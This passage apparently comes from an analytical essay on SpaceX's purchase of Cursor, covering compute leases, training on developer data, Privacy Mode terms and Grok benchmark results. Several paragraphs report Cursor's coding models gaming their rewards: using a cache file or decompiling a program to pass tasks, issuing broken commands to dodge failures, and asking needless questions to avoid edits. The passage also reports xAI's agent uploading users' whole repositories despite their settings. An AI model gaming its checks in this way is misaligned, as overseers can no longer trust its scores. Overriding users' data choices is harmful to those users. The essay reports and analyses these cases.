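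In The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, Stephanie Palazzolo reported that xAI had about 500,000 GPUs and a "model FLOPs utilization" of about 11%. This measures how much useful calculation the chips do for a model, as a share of their theoretical maximum. The widely quoted figure makes xAI look more wasteful than it was. Chips can be switched on and busy while they wait for data from memory or other chips, so 11% utilization doesn't mean that 89% of them sat idle. Still, a researcher at a competitor told Palazzolo that 11% was appallingly low, even though most companies struggle to get above 40%.

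xAI's low utilization gives SpaceX another reason to value Cursor's engineers. Raising it from 11% to 22% would double the useful work from the same chips. The Composer 2 team had the kind of skills xAI needed, having written its own low-level code for Nvidia's newer GPUs and balanced the load between them. There is no public information on whether Cursor's engineers have raised utilization at Colossus.

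SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that it had "sufficient capacity" for its own models and its tenants, and that it could take capacity back if it needed to. It also listed steady demand for inference as a benefit of working with Cursor. That benefit mattered most in April, when SpaceX took the option and had not yet signed either lease. By 16 June, when it agreed to buy the company, it had tenants for about 435,000 GPUs, or roughly three-fifths of the 700,000 in Sacra's count. By then, finding work for idle chips can't have been a strong reason to complete the purchase.

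Anthropic has been able to end its lease of SpaceX's computing power on 90 days' notice since the summer, and Google can do the same from the end of December, so the reported $75 billion from the two leases is far from guaranteed. Google has described its lease as a short-term way to meet a surge in demand, and it is spending heavily on its own data centers. If either company left, SpaceX would have a great many chips to find uses for, and owning Cursor would let it use some of them to serve Cursor's subscribers.

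As long as SpaceX's tenants keep renting, every GPU it uses for Cursor is one it could perhaps have rented out. If it set aside 50,000 GPUs, it would give up about $2.3 billion a year in rent at Anthropic's rate, or about $5 billion at Google's. For comparison, ABI Research put Cursor's annualized revenue at a reported $4 billion. The lost rent is part of the cost of running the in-house model in the earlier example, so that model would save SpaceX less than it appears to. SpaceX would need to make up the lost rent through lower payments to other model companies, new subscribers or a better Grok.

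If SpaceX took its chips back from Anthropic, it would lose up to $15 billion a year in rent and antagonize the company that still supplies Claude to Cursor's users. But keeping the lease helps a competitor, because it gives Anthropic more computing power to run Claude, including for Claude Code. SpaceX can avoid this choice as long as it builds new capacity faster than Grok and Cursor need it.

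## What developer data can teach a model

SpaceX offered Cursor computing power partly to get the company's records of programmers at work. In its prospectus, SpaceX said it expected to improve both model training and inference by using the programmers' prompts, repeated attempts and decisions about software architecture, such as how to divide a program into parts.

Cursor has published fairly good evidence that developer data improves how a model behaves with its users, but the evidence that it helps a model solve harder problems is weaker.

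### What a coding session records

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix the empty-search bug from the first section, rejects the first fix, explains what was wrong, accepts the second and rewrites one line by hand the next morning. A coding tool could record all of this, and training could use each part differently.

| Record | Possible use in training |
|---|---|
| The first request | An example of what programmers ask for and how vaguely they put it |
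| The code the agent read | The situation in which the model had to act |
| The agent's commands and their results | An example of how to use tools, plus a grade if the agent ran tests |
| The rejected fix | A sign that the fix was poor, without the reason |
| The second request | Often the missing reason |
| The accepted fix | An example to imitate |
| The line rewritten the next morning | A late correction that shows a better answer |

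Public code, which every AI company can download, is mostly finished work and rarely includes rejected fixes or the complaints about them. A coding tool's records are unusual because they include both.

In its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor reserves the right to store and train on prompts, code and editor actions from users who have turned off Privacy Mode. All requests pass through Cursor's servers, even when users pay a model company directly and connect their own account. Cursor can therefore record sessions that run on Claude or GPT as well as on Composer.

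The architecture decisions in SpaceX's list are probably the hardest part to use. A programmer accepts or rejects an edit within minutes, but the problems from dividing a program badly may not appear for months, and by then many other changes could also explain them.

### How the records become training

The simplest method is supervised training. The model gets the situation as input, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the edit the programmer accepted. The same method works on whole sessions, where the model learns to predict each next step.

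xAI seems to have used Cursor's records partly in this way. In a post that Aixploria's *Grok V9-Medium* dates to 25 May 2026, Musk wrote that "a lot of Cursor data was added in supplementary training" of a new Grok model, as recorded by Backlist. Reinforcement learning had not yet begun, so this was probably ordinary prediction of text. Cursor later put the amount in Grok 4.5's training at trillions of tokens, taken from real interactions between developers and agents.

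An experiment in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* suggests that this early stage affects later training. Cursor's team gave a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, three different amounts of further training on code, then put each version through the same short round of fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards in reinforcement learning. However, the experiment varied the amount of training on a mix of mostly code, so it doesn't show that user data is better for training than other code.

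Supervised training on accepted edits learns nothing from the rejected ones. Reinforcement learning can use both. It treats the model as a policy, which gives a probability to each action the model could take in a given situation, and it assigns each action a number called the reward. Training looks for the parameters θ that give the highest average reward:

J(θ) = E[R(s, a)]

Here s is a situation, such as the state of the programmer's files, a is an action the policy chooses in that situation, R is the reward, and E is the average over many such cases. After each batch, training makes actions with high rewards more likely and actions with negative rewards less likely.

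The rewards used in training affect how often a model makes suggestions. If an accepted suggestion earns 1, while a rejected suggestion and silence both earn 0, showing a suggestion never earns less than staying silent, so the best policy is to interrupt the programmer constantly. A model learns when to stay silent only if a rejected suggestion earns less than silence.

Tests can supply the reward instead of users. For Composer 2, Cursor had the model try each problem several times and compared the attempts. Suppose the model tries to fix a bug eight times, earning 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. If two attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so the successes score 0.75 above average and the failures 0.25 below. Training reinforces whatever the model did in the two successful attempts. If all eight pass, the model has no difference to learn from and needs a harder problem. Live use can't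 easily provide this comparison, because few programmers would review eight answers to one request.

### Teaching autocomplete when to stay silent

Cursor first used live feedback to train Tab, its autocomplete feature, which predicts a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor used accepted and rejected suggestions to make Tab less distracting. Tab ran whenever a user typed a character or moved the cursor, and handled more than 400 million requests a day.

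GitHub Copilot had an earlier solution, which the three researchers describe from an outsider's 2022 analysis. A small separate model computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score fell below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when a suggestion was worth showing, since Tab already had much more information about the code.

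In their simplified example, Tab should show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and silence earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. Over 100 suggestions, it works out like this:

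| Chance of acceptance | Reward from accepted | Reward from rejected | Total | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5 | −22.5 | −15 | Stay silent |
| 25% | 18.75 | −18.75 | 0 | Either |
| 40% | 30 | −15 | 15 | Show |

The model doesn't need to be given p. If it shows a suggestion half the time in situations where users accept 10%, its average reward there is −0.075. Showing fewer suggestions would raise that toward zero, so the updates push the model to show fewer. Cursor could also choose a different threshold. With 0.5 for acceptance and −0.5 for rejection, the model would show a suggestion only when acceptance was more likely than not, so it would interrupt less but withhold some useful suggestions. Cursor's actual reward also accounted for the size of each suggestion and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

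This method needs fresh data because the calculation behind each update assumes that the suggestions came from the current version of the model. Cursor therefore had to release each new version to users and wait for their reactions before updating the model again. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79, and rejections would fall from 75 to 54. That helps users concentrate, but the results mostly show that Tab had learned when not to make a suggestion. They provide little evidence about whether it wrote better code.

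GitHub used a measure that gets closer to this. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a newer Copilot completion model had a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more "accepted and retained characters". Counting the characters that programmers keep makes it harder for a model to score well by offering only a few safe suggestions. But GitHub, like Cursor, was reporting on its own product.

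RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the same method, in which a coding agent offers completions, users accept or reject them, and a server updates the model. Large numbers of users are harder to get than the method. If a new version raises the acceptance rate from 25% to 25.5%, a company needs about 120,000 suggestions from each version to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. Assuming one in ten of Tab's requests leads to a visible suggestion, Cursor could collect them all in about nine minutes, while a tool with a thousandth of the traffic would need six days. These estimates are rough, partly because suggestions to the same person aren't fully independent, but the advantage of scale is clear. xAI could have copied Cursor's method without buying the company, but it would have had far less feedback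 to train on.

### Training Composer on live use

In 2026 Cursor extended the approach from autocomplete to agents. Cursor normally trains Composer in simulations of a programmer's computer. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out, the person at the keyboard is much harder to simulate than the machine. Their solution was to learn from real sessions:

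1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version of Composer.
2. It converts the users' reactions into rewards and updates the model.
3. It runs the new version on a set of tests, including CursorBench, to catch any unexpected decline.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users and starts again.

A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. It tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users of Auto, the setting that lets Cursor pick the model. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%, and the delay before users got a response fell by 10.3%.

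These gains are modest, but a company could repeat such a cycle many times. The measures are also better than a click on "accept", because a surviving edit is at least one that the developer kept after first seeing it. But Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates or the margins of error, and the measures are close to what the training rewarded. The measures also don't show whether Composer could solve problems it couldn't solve before.

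The shorter delay fits SpaceX's claim that the data would help with inference, since a model that wastes less effort costs less to run. Knowledge of users can also help here without going into the training data. Composer 2's reward included a penalty for effort, which combined the number of tokens, tool calls and turns in one quantity, x:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The settings k and q control how quickly the penalty flattens. If k is 1 and q is 0.5, for example, the first three units of effort add 2.0 to the penalty, while three more after the first 99 add only 0.3. Cursor's team chose this shape because users mind an unnecessary step more on a small task than on one that takes hundreds of steps.

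### Real sessions and synthetic tasks

Cursor uses live feedback but still does much of its training on simulated work. The simulation has to closely match the real product because a model can sometimes detect a fake environment, as Cursor's Federico Cassano explained in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. A model that acts differently in training may learn behavior that doesn't carry over to real work.

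Real sessions are a useful guide to which tasks to simulate. The tasks in CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions, are larger and less fully explained than those in public tests. The median description is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 on the public benchmarks in Cursor's comparison. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on two versions of SWE-bench.

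In one CursorBench task, an engineer reports in a couple of sentences that a process was marked as failed even though its second and third attempts had succeeded. The agent gets some of the code and access to the system's logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a bug in a separate tool that converts the code before it runs, which let an old error survive into later attempts. A company with no coding product could invent a task like this, but it would have to guess how often such problems come up and how people describe them.

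According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company trained its next model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 because the model had begun to get most of its training problems right. One way to make a harder task is to delete a feature from a working program while keeping the rest functional. The model has to rebuild the feature, and the program's existing tests check the result. This method requires working software with good tests, but not anyone's prompts or editing history.

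Synthetic tasks have weaknesses too, because a model can pass the tests without doing the kind of work that Cursor wanted to teach. In one task, Composer 2.5 used a leftover cache file to work out part of the code that Cursor had deleted. In another, it decompiled a finished program to recover the interface it was supposed to reconstruct. Cursor found these cases with automated monitoring, which it needed because a high score alone wouldn't have revealed them.

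Some researchers think reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve on a lucky attempt. If so, training should raise the average score but not the score for the best of several attempts. Both rose for Composer 2, which suggests that training in simulated sessions increased the range of problems it could solve. Cursor's live-use results for Composer 1.5 include no equivalent finding.

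A fair comparison of real sessions and synthetic tasks would train two copies of one model with the same amount of computing power, one on each kind of data, and test both on unfamiliar problems and with real users. Cursor's posts on Tab, live training and Composer 2.5 don't report such a comparison, but the company's choices suggest that synthetic tasks helped more with difficult problem-solving, while real sessions helped more with communication, timing and choosing what to practice. If so, Cursor's data would be most useful to xAI once it had a capable model, but couldn't replace the other work of building one.

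### When users approve of bad code

Users can misjudge code. An agent could respond to the empty-search bug by making the program print "no results" whenever any search fails. The programmer tries an empty search, sees the right message and accepts the change. Weeks later a database fault makes every search fail, and customers see "no results" whatever they search for. Training that rewards acceptance would have reinforced the bad fix, while a test with a broken database would have caught it.

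Measuring whether edits survive helps catch errors that people notice quickly, but it is less useful for code that nobody rereads. People may reread less code as agents write more of it. A model can also earn approval by giving a confident explanation or avoiding difficult work.

Composer found two ways to avoid bad rewards during live training. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those tasks from counting against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Such questions are often useful, but the reward never discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

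Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes such behavior easier to catch, because real users want their work done and complain when it isn't. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. The argument is convincing for tricks that annoy people, like the needless questions, but it doesn't apply to the faulty search fix, which pleased the programmer at the time.

Longer tasks will change the feedback again. In early 2026, users mostly responded within an hour of an edit. As agents work alone for several hours, Cursor expects fewer responses, but each will cover a complete piece of work. That should make each response more informative, although it will be harder to tell which of several hundred steps helped or hurt the result. For Composer 2.5, Cursor partly addressed this problem by inserting a short hint where the model went wrong, then training the model to act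 as if it had seen the hint even when it hadn't.

### Privacy Mode and consent

Cursor can't train on everything that passes through its servers. Before the acquisition, it promised in its terms that when Privacy Mode was on, "Customer Data will not be used for training by Cursor", and outside model providers would not store or train on the data either. But a provider could keep data for investigation if its abuse detectors had flagged it.

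Cursor's terms don't give the share of users who have Privacy Mode on, but the defaults give some indication. According to Defra's *Cursor*, guidance from a British government department, Privacy Mode is on by default for business and enterprise accounts and individual employees can't turn it off, while people on the free and Pro plans choose for themselves. The department told its own staff to keep it on. The data available for training therefore probably comes mainly from individuals and small teams, with relatively little from large companies, whose old and complicated systems are where the "software architecture decisions" SpaceX mentions would be most instructive.

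The terms changed during the acquisition, though less than some users feared. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' legal documents, recorded these changes between the June and July versions:

- Cursor added xAI, under the name SpaceXAI, to the model providers whose retention policies users should read.
- It removed the names of three companies that ran models for it, but kept the statement that such companies may store data temporarily.
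- It deleted a statement that it might share prompts with a model's provider when users chose that model with Privacy Mode off. It also deleted a footnote that had exempted accounts created before 15 October 2025 from this sharing.

Cursor removed the footnote along with the sentence it qualified, so the older accounts didn't clearly lose any protection, but the terms became vaguer. According to ConductAtlas, Cursor also removed an explanation in late August of what happens to code when it indexes a project for searching. ConductAtlas shows that the promise about Privacy Mode remained in the version dated 3 September, after the deal closed. That promise names only Cursor, not its parent company. The separate promise about model providers should also cover xAI, since the terms now list it as one.

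The data sharing before the deal closed is harder to reconcile with what Cursor had told users. In February 2026, Cursor stated in its Slack app directory listing that it might use data from people with Privacy Mode off to improve its product, but "never for third-party training". When Musk announced in May that Cursor data had gone into a Grok model, SpaceX was still a separate company with an option to buy Cursor. Musk didn't specify whose data it was. It might have come from Cursor's own staff or from customers who had agreed to share it, or the two companies might have regarded a jointly trained model as partly Cursor's own.

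In *Warning*, Penn (2026) compared the two companies' policies, found Cursor's significantly stronger for customers without enterprise accounts, and urged those with private data in Cursor to switch tools and request its deletion before the closing. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that Cursor engineers discovered a possible problem that summer while the company was developing Grok Bot, a personal AI agent that SpaceX introduced in August. The investigation shows that the boundary between the companies worried people at Cursor, but it doesn't prove that confidential data reached SpaceX.

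xAI had meanwhile given programmers a reason for distrust. In July a security researcher who goes by Cereblab found that xAI's terminal agent, Grok Build, copied users' entire code repositories to cloud storage. In one test, Cereblab told the agent to reply "OK" and open no files, and it still uploaded everything, including passwords and keys that the owner had deleted months earlier, according to CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026). In another, the model needed 192 kilobytes of data and the agent uploaded 5.1 gigabytes, about 27,800 times as much. Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) adds that the uploads continued even when users had turned off the setting that allowed xAI to use their data to improve its models.

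xAI stopped the uploads with a switch on its own servers, and Musk promised to delete everything it had collected. Outsiders couldn't check whether it did. xAI then published the agent's code, which still contained the upload function in disabled form. Musk also asked users to keep sharing some data because it helped with debugging.

That incident involved xAI's agent, not Cursor, but it affects the value of Cursor's data. SpaceX bought the existing records along with the company. It will get new ones only from users who leave Privacy Mode off, and they can turn it on at any time. Users may share less data if SpaceX uses it more aggressively.

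### What rivals can learn from their own users

Cursor's records are valuable, but Anthropic and OpenAI receive similar information. Claude Code and Codex work through the same loop of requests, commands and test results, and their models need that information to choose the next step, so it reaches the companies' servers during normal use. Each company's agreements with users determine what it may keep or train on. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (March 2026) states that GitHub may use data from its AI features for training unless users opt out.

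The more agents these companies run, the more feedback they can collect. The leaders already had this kind of data, so SpaceX was buying a way to catch up with them and perhaps overtake them in some areas.

Cursor has an advantage over companies that offer only their own models, because the same programmers use Claude, GPT, Composer and Grok in it, often on the same project. Where its agreements allow, Cursor can compare which models' edits programmers keep and which requests lead them to switch models. That could help xAI find the kinds of work Grok does worst and build training tasks for them. xAI could do this without training on rivals' answers, which model companies generally forbid competitors to do. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) cited doubts that SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms. Cursor can make these comparisons only while programmers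 can still choose rivals' models in it.

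## The Grok models built with Cursor

xAI and Cursor released three Grok models together in 2026: Grok 4.5 in July, Grok 4.6 in August and Grok 4.7 in September. They are the first test of SpaceX's claim that working with Cursor would improve Grok. Grok 4.5 came close to the leading coding models on an independent index and cost much less to use. Harder tests have since shown a wider gap, and the companies' announcements don't show how much of the improvement came from Cursor.

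### Grok 4.5

xAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, five weeks before SpaceX completed the purchase. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*, describes an internal memo that compared the model with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The companies had put off the launch earlier that week to make the model more efficient. Musk called it "Opus-class" but faster and cheaper, Axios reported.

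Grok 4.5 is almost certainly based on xAI's V9-Medium base model. Musk said in May that xAI had added a lot of Cursor data to V9-Medium. Machine Heart's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model* gives its size as 1.5 trillion parameters, compared with 0.5 trillion for an older xAI model. Reuters' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026) reports that the training ran on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips.

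Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, as Composer 2 does, but it doesn't give the model's size. Cursor had specialized Composer 2.5 for coding. For Grok 4.5, the two companies added science and engineering problems, research papers and other office work to the trillions of tokens of Cursor data.

They then trained Grok with reinforcement learning on problems that even leading models failed to solve. Engineers specified each problem and a way to check the solution, and large groups of AI agents built and tested the environment where Grok would attempt it. Cursor estimated that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

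Both companies say they trained the model jointly, but they don't explain who did which part. SpaceX had the chips, and Cursor had records of programmers at work. The environments and training method could have come from either company, though they resemble what Cursor had already done for Composer.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran Grok 4.5 in xAI's terminal agent, Grok Build. It scored 76 on the company's Coding Agent Index, level with GPT-5.5 in Codex and just below Anthropic's Fable 5 in Claude Code, and used far fewer tokens. Grok 4.3, from ten weeks earlier, had done poorly on Vibe Code Bench, though that benchmark tests a different kind of work.

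Artificial Analysis later compared Grok 4.5 with newer rivals on version 1.4 of the index, which averages three tests. Besides Terminal-Bench, they are DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, and SWE-Atlas-QnA, which asks technical questions about software. These scores come from Artificial Analysis' *CodexとGrok Build* and *Claude CodeとGrok Build*:

| Agent and model | Index | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Atlas-QnA |
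|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 68 | 60% | 89% | 55% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 65 | 69% | 83% | 43% |
| Grok Build (terminal agent) with Grok 4.5 | 64 | 60% | 84% | 48% |

The average task cost $6.42 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.44 with Grok 4.5, so Grok came within a point of OpenAI's newer model for 38% of the cost.

The index tests a model and its harness together, so Grok Build's harness may explain some of the result. Osmani noted that Grok's results looked a little weaker in a neutral harness. GitHub (2026) also tested Grok 4.5 before adding it to Copilot in late July. It found the model especially good at running several tools at once and at acting directly, which suited it to exploring code and to urgent work. GitHub was about to sell access to the model, so it had some reason to judge it favorably.

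Cursor left its own benchmark, CursorBench, out of Grok 4.5's launch results because the model's training data had accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's code. Cursor built the benchmark from its engineers' sessions, so the model may have seen parts of the answers. Cursor couldn't tell how much this helped and said it had removed the code for future models.

### Grok 4.6

Grok 4.6 followed five weeks later. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), which xAI published under its new name, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describe the training in almost the same words, so they don't reveal who did what either. Neither mentions a new base model. They list these changes:

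- The model had a longer round of supplementary training than Grok 4.5. The material included engineering data and explanations of technical ideas that other models had written.
- Grok 4.5 produced a new set of worked examples for Grok 4.6 to imitate, in several harnesses and subjects. Automated checks removed the bad ones.
- Reinforcement learning covered a wide range of jobs, including web development, computer-aided design and the low-level code that runs on AI chips.

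xAI's table includes four coding tests. FrontierCode, like DeepSWE, consists of software engineering tasks. The rivals' figures are the best that xAI could find, whether from their makers or from public leaderboards.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 | 66.7% | 69.9% | 67.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 54% | 65.9% | 73% | 70% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 (Extended) | 56.6% | 61.3% | 60.6% | 63.6% |
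| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 15.7% | 26% | 34.6% | 34.1% |

Grok 4.6 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on two of the four tests and lost to Fable 5 on all of them. Cognition, an AI startup, ranked Grok 4.6 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol but slightly behind Opus 5 and Fable 5 in a post, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*.

The Terminal-Bench row suggests that Grok 4.5 was further behind in July than it seemed. On version 2.1, Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.5 84% and GPT-5.6 Sol 83%, scores so high that few hard problems were left to separate the two models. On the harder version 3.0, Grok 4.5 scored 15.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.6%. The two results come from different testers and perhaps different harnesses, but the change is very large.

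On 21 August, Musk announced that Grok 4.6 had taken first place on CursorBench at a higher reasoning setting, which lets the model work longer before it answers. It led Fable 5 by 0.3 points, and Cursor, which SpaceX now owned, had made the benchmark, so Grok's lower price was a better reason to choose it than its ranking.

### Grok 4.7

According to The Standard, Musk predicted before the launch of Grok 4.7 that it would surpass all existing models, and said it had 2.1 trillion parameters. It came out on 21 September. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) says that the model has a larger base model than Grok 4.6 and that its reinforcement learning ran longer and used harder problems, many of which take hours to complete. xAI also trained it to work in the harness of Grok Bot, SpaceX's personal agent.

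| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | 40.4% | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 65.2% | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 20.3% | 38.0% | 37.3% | 57.9% |

Grok 4.7 scored nearly twice as high as its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, which in this version tests work that takes several hours, and matched GPT-5.6 Sol. But even by xAI's own figures, Musk's prediction was wrong for coding. Fable 5.1 scored 5.5 points higher than Grok 4.7 on CursorBench and almost 20 points higher on Terminal-Bench.

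xAI also picked a convenient OpenAI model for these rows. GPT-6 Astra was already available for comparison, because the same announcement sets it beside Grok 4.7 on GDPval, a test of professional office work. Grok won that by 1,695 to 1,542 on a rating scale like the one used in chess. The coding rows use the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

Grok's clearest leads were outside programming. It scored 19.6% on a benchmark of legal work, compared with 6.7% for Fable 5.1, and 64.0% in electrical engineering, compared with 56.4% for Fable.

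### What a task costs

All three joint models start at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. The table below shows what one agent job from the earlier subscriber example would cost at September's list prices.

| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens, in / out | $2 / $6 | $4 / $20 | $10 / $50 |
| 400,000 tokens in | $0.80 | $1.60 | $4.00 |
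| 10,000 tokens out | $0.06 | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| Total | $0.86 | $1.80 | $4.50 |

GPT-5.6 Sol costs about twice as much as Grok for this job, and Fable 5.1 about five times as much. This calculation assumes that all three models use the same number of tokens, which they don't in practice. Still, the costs that Musk shared for CursorBench 3.2 have similar proportions: $2.81 per task for Grok 4.6, $5.69 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $17.32 for Fable 5 (24/7 Wall St., *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals*, 2026).

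Long jobs are more expensive than one would expect from the headline price. Osmani warned that the price of Grok 4.5 doubled, to $4 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, once a request passed 200,000 tokens. Agents working on large projects often need requests that long. Cursor reports that Grok 4.7 averaged $10.19 per task on CursorBench 4.1, over 110 steps and about 90,000 tokens. If those are output tokens, they account for only about 54 cents, and the rest presumably paid for text that the harness resent to the model at each step.

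A cheaper model can cost more overall if it fails more often, because somebody has to find and fix its mistakes. Fable 5.1 costs $3.64 more per attempt at the job above than Grok 4.7. If the two models succeed as often as they do on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 57.9% and 38.0% of the time, Fable fails 19.9 percentage points less often. It is then the better buy when a failure costs more than $3.64 ÷ 0.199, or about $18, which is 11 minutes of a programmer's time at $100 an hour. On a job that uses ten times as many tokens, the threshold rises to about $183, so Grok's discount matters most on long jobs whose results are easy to check.

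Composer 2.5 is cheaper still, at $0.50 and $2.50 per million tokens, so the same job costs about 23 cents. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) said the Composer line "appears to be dead" after Grok 4.5 came out, but Cursor said it would keep offering Composer 2.5 and release more models of that size.

These customer prices don't show what Grok costs SpaceX to run. The price stayed the same while the model grew from 1.5 to 2.1 trillion parameters, which could mean xAI found savings elsewhere or accepted a smaller margin to win users. The running cost depends heavily on how many parameters the model uses for each token, and the announcements don't include that number.

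### How much of the improvement came from Cursor

At least four things changed between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5: xAI had a larger base model, newer chips, Cursor's data and help from Cursor's engineers. Any of these could have raised the scores, and an experiment to separate their effects would change one at a time.

| Possible cause | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Cursor's data | Train two copies of one base model, one on Cursor's records and the other on the same amount of other code |
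| Cursor's staff | Apply xAI's old training method and the joint one to the same model, with the same data and chips |
| A larger model | Give the 0.5-trillion and 1.5-trillion-parameter models the same further training |
| More computing power | Test one model at several points in a training run, with the data and method unchanged |

The announcements of the three models include no results of this kind. xAI could run the first experiment on a small model with fairly little compute, and may well have done so, since it would want to know how much Cursor data to use.

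Without such experiments, the best evidence for Cursor's contribution is Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on Artificial Analysis' coding index and confirms that it is built on Kimi K2.5, as Composer 2 was. Since Kimi had scored no better than Grok 4.3 on Vibe Code Bench, Cursor deserves credit for the result, although it made some use of SpaceX's machines. The result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the skill of Cursor's engineers and how much from its data.

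In five weeks, Grok 4.6 improved on Grok 4.5 by about 12 points on DeepSWE and 10 on Terminal-Bench 3.0. If both models share a base, as the announcements suggest, size can't explain these gains. The companies attribute them to longer training, better methods and examples that Grok 4.5 generated, and don't mention new usage data from Cursor. The gains therefore seem to have come from people who had learned to train the model better and had plenty of chips. Some of those people were at Cursor, but outsiders don't know how many.

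xAI would have improved without Cursor as well. Musk announced that V9-Medium had finished training about five weeks after the April agreement, so xAI must have planned a much larger Grok before then and had probably begun to train it. Grok 4.3, which came out nine days after that agreement, was already a big advance on Grok 4.20. The size of the base model also changed again in Grok 4.7, along with the length and difficulty of its reinforcement learning, so that step can't settle the matter either.

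Grok's strong results in law and electrical engineering are some evidence that Cursor's data was not the main cause of the model's performance, since records of people writing software should help least in those fields. Cursor's staff could still have contributed a lot, because the joint training covered office work as well as code.

SpaceX tends to credit Cursor's data, while Cursor tends to credit SpaceX's GPUs. In *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, Peers noted with some surprise that SpaceX's AI unit was now releasing products of value to businesses. "A little help" may understate Cursor's role, given what Composer 2.5 could do. From the evidence, I think Cursor's engineers and their training methods mattered a good deal, as did the larger base model, but the separate value of the usage data remains unproven.

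### Grok 4.7 and the newest rivals

In late November, Cursor still listed Grok 4.7 as its newest Grok, while Anthropic had moved on to Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Grok Build* scores Fable 5.2 in Claude Code at 58 and Grok 4.7 in Grok Build at 42. These scores come from version 2.1 of the Coding Agent Index, so they aren't comparable with the 76 and 64 that Grok 4.5 received on earlier versions.

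The current index in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* gives equal weight to 132 software engineering tasks from FrontierCode, 66 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 124 technical questions. Each agent tries every task three times. With that many tasks, a 16-point gap is too large to attribute to chance. It is also four times the gap between Grok 4.5 and Opus 5 on version 1.4. The increase probably comes partly from harder tests, as happened with Terminal-Bench, and partly from Anthropic's newer model.

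Grok 4.7 probably trails GPT-6.2 Astra in coding as well. It was only about level with GPT-5.6 Sol, from an earlier generation of OpenAI's models, and xAI chose not to show coding scores for GPT-6 Astra. This is an inference from older models, and a direct comparison could show that Grok 4.7 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than it trails Fable 5.2. The tables that xAI and Cursor published with the joint models include no version of Gemini, so they can't be used to rank Grok 4.7 against Gemini 4.

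## Cursor's users and corporate customers

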